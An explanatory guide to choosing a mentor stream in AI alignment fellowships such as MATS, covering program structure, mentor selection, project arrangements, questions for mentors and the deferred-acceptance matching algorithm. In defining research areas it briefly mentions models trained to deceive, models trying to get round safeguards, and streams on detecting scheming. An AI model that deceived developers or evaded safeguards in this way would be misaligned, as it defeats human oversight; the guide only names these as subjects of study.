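# Choosing a first mentor's research stream in AI alignment fellowships

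## What a mentored alignment fellowship is, and who decides which streams exist

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check whether they do. Developers train today's models on data and feedback rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so a model can pick up aims or habits that nobody chose. It can also behave well in tests but badly elsewhere. Researchers disagree about which of these dangers matter most and what work would reduce them, so newcomers have to choose a problem to work on before they have seen much of the field.

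A mentored alignment fellowship is a months-long funded program in which a newcomer, the fellow, does research under a named senior researcher, the mentor. Each mentor has a research agenda, meaning a chosen set of questions and methods and a reason for thinking they matter, so choosing a mentor mostly means choosing an agenda too.

Much of the vocabulary comes from MATS, a nonprofit that has run such a program since late 2021 and whose initials now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* defines a stream as organised around a research agenda and led by one or more mentors, who guide fellows through related projects. A track is a broad research area that contains several streams. Older documents call fellows "scholars", as MATS did until recently. MATS compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors, which is about right, although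 the main program lasts only ten to twelve weeks.

The common kinds of stream are easy enough to tell apart:

- Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network to work out how it produces its answers.
- Evaluations researchers build tests of what a model can do, or tends to do, that might be dangerous.
- Researchers who work with model organisms deliberately train a flaw such as deception into a model, so that they can study it under controlled conditions.
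- Oversight research is about supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Its close neighbour, control, is about using a model safely even if the model is trying to get round its safeguards.
- Theory streams use mathematics or philosophy. One in Summer 2026 tried to clarify the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system.
- Governance streams study laws, company policies and international agreements.

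### MATS in December 2026

MATS now has seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. Interpretability, evaluations, model organisms and oversight mostly fall under Empirical, so a track's name is a poor guide to a fellow's daily work. MATS added Founding & Field-Building and Biosecurity with the Autumn 2026 cohort, its first autumn cohort and part of what it described as a move to three fellowships a year.

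That autumn cohort finished on December 4, 2026. The next cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, and MATS has already sent offers for it. Applications open on December 17 for the cohort after that, which runs from June 1 to August 20.

Fellows in the winter cohort receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 over twelve weeks, along with travel, housing and weekday meals in Berkeley or London. MATS also provides a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks and up to $8,000 on others. It expects fellows to do forty hours of research a week. Mentors must meet with each fellow for at least one hour a week and exchange messages in between. Some give much more time, and MATS says two to three hours a week is not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley that hosts a stream.

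Research managers are MATS employees who meet most fellows and mentors weekly and help with planning and stalled projects. MATS says they may also offer career advice, productivity coaching and help with publication. Because they work with both the mentor and the fellow, the fellow has a second person to talk to who knows the project but did not choose the agenda.

After the main program, fellows can apply for an extension phase of six or twelve more funded months, and about 80% of those who apply get in. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and in January 2026 MATS said it also used double-blind review of the work fellows had submitted during the program. At that time, about three quarters of all fellows continued, and the extension made up around 60% of all the time fellows spent at MATS. The initial offer is for twelve weeks, but most fellows will probably stay for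 nine to fifteen months, and their first mentor has a large say in whether they can stay on.

MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants. Its summer 2026 cohort, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, was its largest up to then. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's application data, counts roughly 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for that cohort, or about one offer for every eighteen applicants.

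### Three ways of assigning a mentor

Programs differ in when fellows learn who their mentor will be. At MATS, they normally learn this before admission. People apply to tracks, then to particular streams, and receive at most one offer, for a place in a stream. Those who accept know the agenda, and usually the mentor, months before the start date.

One large exception within MATS is a group of mentors led from Anthropic, the AI company, who share a single application called the "Anthropic Stream" (the "megastream" in Summer 2026). MATS considers each applicant to this stream for all of its Anthropic mentors. Fellows hear project pitches after the program begins, have about a week to try projects out, and get a primary mentor in the second week. So when they receive an offer, they know the family of research agendas they will work within, but not the particular one.

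The Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic runs itself, works like that throughout. It began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic set the application deadline for January 20, 2025 and scheduled "project selection & mentor matching" for that March, so it picked the fellows first and then paired them with mentors. The program now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 fellows. Anthropic says that mentors pitch project ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. All the projects fall within Anthropic's research priorities, though these range widely, from interpretability to security to model welfare.

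Astra, the fellowship of the Berkeley research centre Constellation, is harder to classify because its two "streams", one empirical and one for strategy and governance, are each much closer to a MATS track. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists eleven mentors under the first and more than thirty under the second. The current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays $8,400 a month. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, empirical fellows meet their mentors and hear pitches from their host organisation at the start of the program. Mentors are involved earlier in the other stream. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* puts a round of mentor-specific screening, such as a work test or a request for writing samples, before the final interview.

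In practice, particular mentors seem to matter to admission on the empirical side too. yeedrag, who wrote up a season of applying to these programs, notes that Astra's streams are "not per-mentor like MATS". But yeedrag had work tests from two host organisations, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, then an interview with a Google DeepMind researcher, and finally an acceptance from a named mentor. This is one person's experience of one round, but Astra applicants should probably expect a host to judge them, even where the form asks only for a broad area.

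Early assignment gives applicants certainty, while late assignment lets them learn more about the mentors before committing. Which is worth more depends on how settled the applicant's interests are. LASR, a London program, admits people first, then forms them into teams and gives them a project. yeedrag disliked this arrangement because applicants have no idea whether any of the projects will appeal to them. That is a real risk for someone with a definite topic in mind. But an applicant who has read a few papers and likes several areas about equally may learn more from a week of pitches than from a month of reading mentors' web pages. None of the three programs appears to have published a comparison of how fellows fare under the two arrangements.

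### How MATS chooses its mentors

More researchers want to mentor at MATS than the program can support, so someone has to choose among them. For the Winter 2024-25 cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they expected to take 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for about 80.

MATS published an unusually full account of how it made these decisions. In what it called a "chain of trust", MATS selects advisors, advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their own projects, with MATS staff overseeing each step. MATS says it does this because its staff are not experts in every branch of the field and need to rely on the judgement of people who are.

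MATS cut a list of around 100 possible advisors to about 30 and invited them, and twelve were available. They came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations, and most of them worked in several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), six on interpretability, five on evaluations or demonstrations of misbehaviour, five on governance or security, and three on oversight. Only three worked on any of cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations (the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it reasons), and only one of them worked on agent foundations.

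Each advisor gave an overall score from 1 to 10 to the applicants they knew enough about. They could also state their confidence, declare a conflict of interest and say how many fellows the applicant should have. Most advisors focused on applicants in their own area. The median applicant got scores from four advisors, and all but one applicant got at least three.

MATS then decided mainly by average score, generally accepting anyone at 7 or above. It took some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to correct for biases it suspected in its panel. In neglected areas, it gave extra weight to the specialists. It based the number of fellows per mentor on the advisors' recommendations and scores and, for returning mentors, on ratings from research managers and past fellows. MATS later admitted one latecomer because they were very prominent in the field. Several mentors took fewer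 fellows than they could have, so MATS offered places to others and turned to its waiting list, ending with 77 fellows.

The results by track, from MATS's counts, with the rates worked out from them:

| Track, Winter 2024-25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight & control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
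| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency (cooperative AI, agent foundations, value learning) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

Interpretability drew the most mentor applicants and had the lowest acceptance rate, yet the accepted mentors had the largest streams. MATS doesn't explain why. A shortage of sympathetic reviewers is unlikely to be the reason, since half the panel worked in the field. Perhaps the advisors thought the area already had enough mentors, or a popular area may attract more weak applications.

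This process mainly selects for agendas that several established researchers independently think are good. Averaging the scores is known to disadvantage agendas that a few people find brilliant and others find misguided, which are fairly common in alignment because people disagree about the basics. For example, an applicant with scores of 10, 9, 4 and 3 has a mean of 6.5, which leaves the decision to MATS's discretion, while four lukewarm 7s go straight through. The discretionary band and the extra weight for specialists both help such agendas, but outsiders can't tell how much because MATS does not publish the scores.

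MATS checks mentoring skill less thoroughly. It wanted to take this skill into account, and for returning mentors it had ratings from research managers and fellows, but for first-time mentors it had only the application form and whatever an advisor knew. A mentor's place on the list is therefore decent evidence that experts respect their research, but rather weaker evidence that they are good to work under.

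One commenter criticized the panel, objecting that a count of advisors by field gives outsiders almost nothing to check, and asked for names. MATS answered that anonymity protects honest ratings, as in academic peer review, and that the integrity of the process depends on the "editors", meaning its own team and its main funders. It later published ten of the twelve names with their consent. Some of the advisors also wanted to be mentors, and MATS says it discarded their ratings of themselves. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, for example, advised on that cohort and was pitching projects to fellows in Summer 2026. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small. Discarding self-ratings removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an advisor can still honestly prefer work that resembles their own.

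### Whether the process has changed

For Summer 2025, MATS planned to repeat this process nearly unchanged. It kept the ten named advisors and added five, including Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who work on cooperation between AI agents, an area where the first panel had little expertise. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 would-be mentors and 57 mentors in the cohort, about half, up from 44% the time before.

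There seems to be no comparable public account for any later cohort. Mentors still apply. *Jake Mendel*, MATS's profile of a mentor from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes an invitation to apply as a mentor for the Winter and Summer 2027 cohorts. There is no public information on whether a panel still scores applicants, or what cut-off it uses if so.

MATS grew from 38 mentors and 77 fellows in Winter 2024-25 to 100 mentors and 120 fellows in Summer 2026, so the number of mentors grew much faster than the number of places. The published figures are consistent with a lower bar for mentors, a larger supply of good mentors, or just more mentors sharing fellows in big joint streams.

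Until recently, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. *MATS fellow selection* reports that Summer 2026 was the first cohort in which MATS reviewed applications centrally before streams saw them. Mentors still choose their fellows, but from a pool that MATS has already narrowed.

How much freedom fellows have over their projects varies by stream. In Autumn 2026, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks said they would assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor offered "wide latitude", including ideas the mentor had not thought of, subject to agreement. Several others planned to give fellows a short list of projects to choose from. Fellows in many streams therefore choose their projects, but nearly always within limits the mentor sets.

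### Choosing from a list that others drew up

An applicant to MATS therefore chooses among agendas that funders, staff, advisors and the mentors themselves have already screened. This mostly helps newcomers, because someone a month into the field cannot reliably tell a promising research direction from a dead end, and a dozen experienced people have tried to do so.

An agenda may be missing from the list of streams for reasons other than its merit. MATS had only about 80 places to fill in Winter 2024-25 and turned down more than half of the researchers who applied to be mentors, and other researchers never apply. The number of places in an area does not measure its importance either, because it depends on who applied, how many fellows each mentor was willing to take, and who had time to sit on the panel. Applicants also cannot see whether a mentor cleared the bar of 7 or was accepted with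 a lower score for the sake of variety.

Applying to several programs widens the choice less than the number of programs suggests. Shlegeris and Mendel are both on Constellation's list of Astra mentors. The Anthropic and OpenAI mentors on that list take part through fellowships their companies run with Constellation. Anthropic researchers also lead the largest joint stream at MATS. A person who applies to all three programs will meet many of the same people, and if those people all overlook something, it will probably be missing from all three lists.

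Fellows can sometimes pursue their own ideas instead of choosing from the list. Constellation takes a small number of fellows who do their own strategy research rather than work on a mentor's priorities, though it says its bar for them is high. Fellows in MATS's Anthropic stream may pitch projects as well as hear pitches. Both routes suit people who already have a worked-out idea, which most newcomers don't yet have.

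## Comparing mentors and streams before applying

Most applicants will choose an existing stream, and the research topic is only part of that choice. Two mentors who study the same question can differ in how much of the thinking they leave to the fellow, how often they are around and how they react when an experiment fails. Applicants usually know the topics by the time they apply, because mentors advertise them, but they have to find out about these other differences themselves.

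MATS asks applicants to its Empirical track to rank the streams they apply to, so their comparison needs to produce a ranking as well as a shortlist.

### How mentors differ

The most important difference between mentors is probably the job they want a fellow to do. Some want an engineer to implement experiments. Some want something closer to a research assistant, who will help develop the mentor's agenda. Others hope for someone who can find a useful line of research in the area and pursue it without much direction.

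Fellows who misjudge how much direction a mentor will give can have a bad start. In MATS's summer 2023 cohort, some wavered in the early weeks because they expected direction from mentors who wanted them to choose their own, and not every mentor had made this clear. Others received a ready-made project when they would have liked more freedom. One fellow from that cohort had the rough impression that junior mentors more often wanted collaborators to help develop their research, while senior mentors with mature agendas wanted either people to run experiments or people who could find their own topics. Because this is one person's view of one summer, a mentor's seniority is at most a reason to ask how much direction they plan to give.

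The engineer's job gives a lot of practice at running experiments and a good chance of finishing something, but little practice at choosing a question. Working on someone else's question may also affect how the fellow sees the field. A fellow who works independently gets practice at choosing questions, but may spend a third of the program finding out that two ideas don't work. An assistant gets some practice at both running experiments and choosing questions, and sees up close how an experienced researcher decides what to do next.

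Some researchers think that undergraduates and new PhD students overrate hard, ambitious projects. They think a first project should teach skills the fellow will use again and add at least a little to the field, but otherwise be about as easy as possible. For example, a fellow could replicate a published result and then study in more detail how it changes with the model's architecture. Few people will know more about that result afterwards, even if the work sounds dull. It is therefore a good sign if a mentor suggests such projects. If the suggested project would teach the wrong skills, the solution is another easy project that teaches the right ones.

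Others have seen the opposite mistake. The top computer science PhD programs tend to admit people who already have a paper, often from a straightforward project with a fixed end date, and those people may keep choosing safe projects for too long. The researcher who raised this objection agreed that many early MATS fellows had been too ambitious. Nobody seems to have measured which mistake is more common among fellows now, so applicants should probably look at their own record. They need an easy project if they have abandoned several big ideas, but can consider a riskier one if they have already finished a couple of replications.

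One rough check on a project is whether the fellow could explain it to any other fellow in about three minutes, including why it matters and what would count as success. This works less well in interpretability, where the listener may need a lot of theory first, so a newcomer has to rely more on the mentor's judgement.

Mentors also differ in how available they are. In the summer of 2023, some came into the office regularly, while others almost never did, even though they lived in the area. Some read drafts closely and answer messages in detail, and some have assistants or PhD students who can help. A remote mentor does not always give less time. One team in that cohort had a mentor on another continent and thought it got more mentoring time than the bottom quarter of teams. But distance made open-ended discussion harder, and problems were easier to hide because the mentor never visited the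 office. A member of the team later wished they had realised sooner that they could treat the mentor as a collaborator rather than a boss who needed reports.

Mentors' standards vary a lot, including how hard they expect people to work. *The serious people are in War Mode*, an account by a fellow who worked in MATS's shard theory stream from January to March 2026, estimates that most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours a day from Monday to Friday, plus 2 to 8 on Saturday. That is at least 50 hours before the weekend, compared with the 40 that MATS asks for. This is one person's guess, but it gives anyone with children, poor health or another commitment a reason to find out what hours people in a particular stream work.

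How mentors give feedback depends partly on their temperament. Some praise readily and others hardly at all, which some fellows find disheartening. Some mentors also volunteer their criticisms, so their silence means that things are going reasonably well. Others wait to be asked, and a fellow who mistakes their silence for approval can lose weeks.

Since MATS selects mentors mainly for their research, their skill at mentoring varies. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that mentors improved their mentoring abilities by 18% on average. This figure is hard to interpret, but it suggests that many of them had something to learn. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is one of the more experienced mentors, and according to MATS has worked with about 60 of its fellows.

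A mentor's connections help when a project needs advice from a senior specialist, and they may help later with jobs. Newcomers probably overrate both connections and status. One researcher advised ignoring a mentor's status unless it came from excellent research. An applicant can check this by reading two of the mentor's recent papers and asking whether they would be worth reading if someone else had written them.

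Professional boundaries are awkward to ask about. Fellows who stay in Berkeley for a while may join a social scene that includes some mentors, with parties, romances and old grievances. Some mentors keep their working relationships more separate from this scene than others do. These boundaries matter more than they would between ordinary colleagues, because a MATS fellow needs the mentor's endorsement to get an extension.

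### Who picks the project

Stream descriptions on the MATS website often briefly explain how fellows and mentors decide on a project. This is the best public clue to the work the mentor has in mind for a fellow. The arrangements fall roughly into four kinds.

In some streams the mentor sets the direction. Two mentors who study scheming, the possibility that a model secretly works against its developers, write on MATS's Empirical page, "We will set the high-level project direction". They offer a one-hour meeting each week and usually answer messages within a day. MATS's *Evan Fields* describes a stream on detecting biological threats in which Fields will pick one of two broad projects based on the needs of the detection team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also says the stream is a poor fit for fellows who mainly want to publish research.

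Other mentors offer several projects. In a biosecurity stream on physical defences such as protective equipment and shelters, the mentors provide "a short list of projects" and discuss with each fellow which would suit them. According to MATS, meetings take 30 to 60 minutes a week.

In some other streams, the mentor and fellow choose the project together. Abram Demski, who works on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, talks with fellows about the current state of the research and their interests, "aiming to settle on a topic by or before week 2". According to MATS's Theory page, Demski offers each fellow a weekly one-hour individual meeting, as well as a two-hour group meeting.

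A few mentors give fellows wide latitude. In MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, mentors from Halcyon, which backs new organisations in AI safety and biosecurity, promise "full freedom" to fellows who want to build a product or an organisation, and expect them to arrive with rough ideas. The mentors schedule a 45-minute meeting every other week and will add more when needed. Generalists in the same stream have much less choice, because Halcyon wants them to work on matching people with its portfolio companies.

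These kinds overlap. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, assigns projects by default but lets fellows pitch their own, according to MATS's *Redwood Research* (December 2025). In a London theory stream that MATS lists, the mentor suggests a few problems, gives fellows time to try each, and expects them to be working almost entirely on one by the third week. "We will talk through project ideas" can also cover a wide range of projects. At the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the ideas might be new scenarios, policy proposals, economic models or almost any other strategic question, judging by MATS's *AI Futures Project*.

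The table shows the number of streams of each kind on six of MATS's seven track pages, with eight streams per page. The figures are from November 2026 for Empirical, Theory, Biosecurity and Strategy & Forecasting, October for Founding & Field-Building, and August for Policy & Governance. "Mixed" covers mentors who offer more than one arrangement. The Anthropic stream, which has project pitches, counts as a list.

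| Track page | Mentor sets direction | List or pitches | Settled together | Wide latitude | Mixed | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Theory | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Biosecurity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy & Forecasting | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Founding & Field-Building | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy & Governance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
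| All six, each stream once | 2 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 3 | 15 |

The last row adds up to 38, not 48, because several streams appear under more than one track. In 14 of the 23 streams whose mentors explain how they choose projects, the mentor and fellow choose together. *Applying to MATS* (2026) similarly describes most fellows' projects as "typically scoped in collaboration with their mentor" in the early weeks.

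The Empirical track looks different. None of the three mentors or groups who explained their method there in November settles projects jointly, though three is a small sample for MATS's largest track. An earlier version of the page, from May 2026, described nine Empirical streams, and in seven of them the mentors also normally supplied the projects, either by assigning them or by proposing several. This may be because experiments depend more on code and equipment that the mentor's group already has. Someone who wants to bring their own question to an empirical stream should check that the mentor will consider it.

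The 15 streams with no information on project choice are a large share of the total. For these, an applicant should look for a fuller page on the stream and, failing that, write to the mentor.

### Meeting times, fit and old pages

Some mentors promise less than MATS's minimum of an hour a week. Halcyon offers 45 minutes every other week, or about four and a half hours over a twelve-week program. MATS's *TAIGR* lists more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week, or at least 24 hours in all, with Stephen Casper of Harvard, who leads a stream on technical AI governance. Applicants should go by the mentor's figure, not the program's, and ask about it if it looks low, since a stalled project is harder to rescue when the mentor has little time.

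Mentors also divide their time differently between groups, pairs and individuals. Arthur Conmy, who tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, held a weekly hour for the group in Summer 2026 and often arranged extra meetings with individual fellows. In a stream on monitoring AI agents for scheming, everyone works on the same project and joins the same two one-hour calls. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda promised each pair of fellows an hour and a half. One theory mentor, who studies how groups of agents interact, plans to spend about two days a week with fellows in person and be broadly available for discussion. A single number of hours can't capture these differences, but a fellow who thinks best in conversation should probably value the two days very highly.

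Some mentors offer one kind of help but not another. Cohen, the biosecurity mentor who gives fellows wide latitude, spends half an hour every Monday and Thursday giving them strategic advice drawn from epidemiology and US research policy, but warns, "I will not debug code" (MATS, *Byron Cohen*). This would be fine for an experienced engineer who knows little about pandemics. A biologist who has just learned to program would need to find technical help elsewhere.

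Conditions on publishing matter to anyone who needs a paper. Fourth Eon, a company that works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, requires fellows to sign a confidentiality agreement and let the company review their work before publication, because some findings could help an attacker. These conditions are reasonable in biosecurity, but a fellow should know about them before the project starts.

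Old stream descriptions can mislead applicants. In May 2026, MATS's *Systems Security* included a stream on GPU side channels, which are signals such as power use or radio emissions that leak information from a computer chip. Its mentors offered two to four hours of working together each week, plus an hour's check-in. By November, what appears to be the same stream was under Gabriel Kulp's group, Intelligence Security Laboratories, and MATS's *ISL* listed its style as "Light-touch", with half an hour of one-to-one meetings a week. The description of the project selection process was almost word for word the same. An applicant who relied on the spring version would have expected perhaps six to ten times as much contact as the November version offered.

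### Three streams compared

Suppose an applicant has a maths degree, has worked as a software engineer in London for three years and has replicated one interpretability paper at weekends. She wants to learn to run experiments well and to finish something she can show an employer. She worries about models that deceive their developers but has no research question of her own, and she would prefer to stay in London. She is considering three streams, based on their mentors' 2026 descriptions.

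David Lindner works at Google DeepMind on detecting and preventing scheming. According to MATS's *David Lindner*, fellows choose a project from a predefined list, and Lindner tells applicants not to expect to work on their own research idea. Fellows work in teams of two or three, through a series of short research sprints with regular deadlines. Each project has one weekly meeting, and Lindner expects fellows to run experiments and settle the small details fairly independently. She would learn to get experiments done quickly with other people, on a subject she already cares about, but would learn less about how to find a good question.

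Lee Sharkey, of the interpretability company Goodfire, wants better ways to take neural networks apart. Sharkey's team developed parameter decomposition, a method meant to split a network's learned parameters into simpler pieces that researchers can understand one by one. Projects should at least draw on this approach or related ideas. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey and the fellows agree on a direction through discussion, and Sharkey won't tell them what to work on because motivation matters too much to good research. So she would learn to choose and defend a question within a demanding mathematical agenda. Sharkey is in London too. The description gives no meeting time, which is a real gap for someone who has never led a project.

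Casper's stream covers safeguards for open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), AI incidents and the technical side of AI law. Casper refines ideas with fellows over several rounds and puts most weight on a clear explanation of how the work would have an effect. She would learn to connect technical research to policy and to write for an academic audience. Casper promises the most time of the three mentors but also asks for the most experienced fellows. Casper is looking for people who are interested in academia and have already taken projects from an idea to publication, mostly independently. Casper is based in Boston and lists a strong preference for Berkeley and a weak one for London.

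She should rank Lindner first, then Sharkey, then Casper. Lindner's stream matches what she wants to learn, and its deadlines make her more likely to finish. The fixed list is only a small drawback because she has no project to give up. Sharkey comes second because she knows the mathematics and has tried interpretability, though she might spend weeks settling on a question. Casper is generous with meetings, but that doesn't make up for a poor fit with her experience, career plans and where she wants to live.

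This doesn't make Lindner's stream the best of the three. An applicant who has a PhD and several published papers and wants to get better at choosing problems might well rank it last. They would then choose between Sharkey and Casper mostly by whether they would rather explain networks or influence how governments regulate them.

It helps to decide which two or three aims matter most before reading the descriptions. An applicant who scores every mentor on ten qualities and adds up the results can end up preferring someone decent at everything to someone who offers exactly what the applicant needs. The remaining qualities are more useful for ruling streams out.

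### Questions for mentors and former fellows

Mentors often don't volunteer how they work, but many will explain if asked, especially once they have decided they want the applicant. At MATS, however, Empirical applicants first rank streams before the mentors' interviews, so it is worth asking the important questions by email beforehand. Four seem particularly useful:

- What did your last fellows do in their first two weeks, and who decided that? If the answer describes an engineer and the applicant wants to be an independent researcher, or the reverse, the stream should drop even if the research is excellent.
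- How much time would I have with you alone, and will you be away during the program? In the example above, a reliable weekly hour from Sharkey would make second place safer. If Sharkey expected to be away for a month, a stream with closer supervision should probably overtake it.
- What would you be pleased to see at the end? A mentor who wants an internal tool should move down the list of a fellow who needs a publication. For someone who wants to build things, the same answer is a reason to move the mentor up.
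- Do you expect to support extensions? Most fellows continue after the main program, so a mentor who expects to be too busy by then is a worse choice for anyone whose project will need nine months.

Former fellows are generally a better source than the mentor, because they know what happened as well as what the mentor intended. Most would probably answer a short personal message with specific questions. Their names are often easy to find. Kulp, for example, links to three papers on earlier fellows' projects. Some former fellows have since become mentors, including four of the eleven Redwood listed in December 2025, who had attended MATS. They know the group well, but they would be describing a colleague, so it also helps to reach someone who left.

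- How often did you really meet? A mentor who regularly cancelled should fall below a slightly less interesting one who turned up.
- What happened when an experiment failed or you disagreed? If the mentor became hard to reach, or the fellow felt unable to admit the problem, a newcomer should move the stream well down. An experienced researcher may be able to live with it.
- What hours did people work? If the answer is sixty a week and the applicant can manage forty, it should come off the list unless the mentor credibly says that forty is enough.
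- Who should not apply to this stream? People find this easier to answer honestly than whether they liked their mentor, and the answer may describe the applicant.
- Did the mentor keep professional boundaries? A credible account of serious misconduct should remove the stream from the list altogether.

Second-hand impressions and a mentor's public posts are weaker evidence, though they can help when two streams otherwise seem about equally good. A former fellow who is lukewarm about a mentor may have been a poor match, but if two people who worked with the mentor in different years make the same complaint, it is probably true.

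## Applying to streams, ranking them and being matched

MATS asks applicants to rank streams in order of preference, collects a ranking of applicants from each stream, and uses both to decide who gets which offer. Applicants may wonder whether to submit their real order or one that favours the streams most likely to take them. The answer depends on how MATS combines the rankings, which it has not fully explained.

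### The stages for Winter 2027

Applications for the Winter 2027 MATS cohort opened on August 18, 2026 and closed on September 6. The first stage was a general application. Applicants described their background, chose one or more tracks and named two referees. MATS told applicants to set aside a few hours. They had to write two answers of about 200 to 600 words, take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and answer up to three more questions for some tracks.

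MATS forbids applicants from using language models for any part of an application unless a form or work test explicitly allows it, and says it may disqualify anyone who breaks this rule.

The second stage, in September, differed by track. Empirical applicants first took one or two standard assessments of technical skill and "research taste", roughly a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Those who did well enough then applied to particular streams and ranked them. Applicants to the other six tracks went straight to choosing streams. Most stream applications consist of a few short answers, but some require a longer research proposal. Applicants can apply to any number of streams within the tracks where they have advanced to this stage.

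Mentors reviewed the applications to their own streams from October to early November. Many held interviews or set work tests, and the mentors in each stream then ranked the applicants they wanted. A final matching process used the rankings from both mentors and applicants, and MATS sent offers in early to mid-November.

Empirical applicants rank streams before the interviews. The interviews can change their minds, so being able to revise the ranking afterwards would help. MATS lets applicants edit their answers until the application period ends but does not explain whether they can reorder their streams after the interviews, so it is worth asking early.

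### How earlier rounds worked

MATS used to leave most of the application process to individual streams. For Winter 2026, applicants filled in a short common form and then a separate application for each stream they wanted. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* said that streams had no standard way of evaluating applicants, so not hearing about an interview did not necessarily mean rejection. Mentors judged applicants mainly on the application to their own stream, but could also see their applications to other streams.

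A strong applicant could end up with several mentors to choose from. One applicant for summer 2024 interviewed with twelve mentors, five of whom said yes, and logged 31 hours on the process. This was unusual even then, but it let the applicant choose between mentors after talking to them.

The number of applicants is probably one reason for the change. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports between 878 and 1,454 completed applications for each of the four cohorts before Summer 2026, and 2,210 for Summer 2026. For that cohort, MATS used a language model to screen out people who clearly fell short, and then to grade the rest against a set of criteria. For Empirical applicants, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed the first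 screen but only 804 reached the mentors, so the central score turned away more people than the mentors did.

### Deferred acceptance

Economists call the last step two-sided matching, which means assigning people to places using the rankings both sides submit. The standard method is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Their paper, *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, is short and can be followed with almost no mathematics.

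In the applicant-proposing version, each applicant first proposes to their top choice. Each stream provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Each rejected applicant then proposes to the next stream on their list. The streams compare these new applicants with the ones they have kept, and again keep only those they rank highest. Acceptances are called "deferred" because none is final until the proposals run out. A computer can do this from the submitted lists in a moment.

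Suppose three applicants want places in three streams, each of which has one place:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | X | Z | Y |
| Chloe | Y | X | Z |
| Stream X | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
| Stream Y | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| Stream Z | Ana | Ben | Chloe |

The procedure takes four rounds:

1. Ana and Ben propose to X, and Chloe proposes to Y. X prefers Ben to Ana, so it keeps Ben and rejects Ana. Y keeps Chloe.
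2. Ana proposes to Y. Y prefers her to Chloe, so it keeps Ana and rejects Chloe.
3. Chloe proposes to X. X prefers her to Ben, so it keeps Chloe and rejects Ben.
4. Ben proposes to Z, which has nobody yet and keeps him.

The result is Ana at Y, Ben at Z and Chloe at X, so all three applicants get their second choice. Ana and Chloe would both get their first choice if they swapped places, and Ben would still be at Z. But Ben prefers X to Z, and X ranks Ben above Ana, so Ben and X would both do better by leaving that arrangement and matching with each other.

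Gale and Shapley call an assignment unstable if an applicant and a college would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Deferred acceptance never produces an unstable assignment, because an applicant who prefers another college to their final match must already have proposed to it and been rejected for someone the college ranked higher. They also proved that when applicants propose, each applicant does at least as well as in any other stable assignment.

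Now suppose Chloe withdraws before the match. Ana and Ben both propose to X, which keeps Ben. Ana moves on to Y, and Ben stays at X, his first choice. If he had guessed that X was out of reach and ranked Z first, Z would have taken him in the first round and he would never have proposed to X. Ranking Z first wouldn't have helped him with Chloe in the match either, because he would have got Z both ways.

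With longer lists too, a stream compares everyone who proposes to it, however late, so an applicant doesn't lose a place by trying another stream first. Ben was just as likely to get Z after X rejected him as he would have been if he had proposed to Z first.

### When honest ranking is safe

When applicants propose, none of them can get a better place by ranking streams in anything other than their true order of preference, whatever everyone else does. The economist Alvin Roth explains in his review *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007) that this also holds when a stream takes several fellows. It doesn't hold for the streams' own rankings of applicants. Roth also showed that no method that always gives a stable result can make honest ranking the best choice for everyone on both sides.

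If streams make the proposals, an applicant can sometimes get a better match by leaving acceptable streams off their list. Suppose Dev prefers stream V to W and Elif prefers W to V, while V's first choice is Elif and W's is Dev. V makes an offer to Elif and W makes one to Dev. Each applicant has only one offer and keeps it, so both end up with their second choice. If Dev had listed only V, he would have turned W down, and W would have made an offer to Elif. She would have dropped V for W, and V would then have made an offer to Dev, giving him his first choice.

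To do this safely, Dev has to know a great deal about everyone else's rankings. If V could have taken a candidate it ranked above him, he would have had no place.

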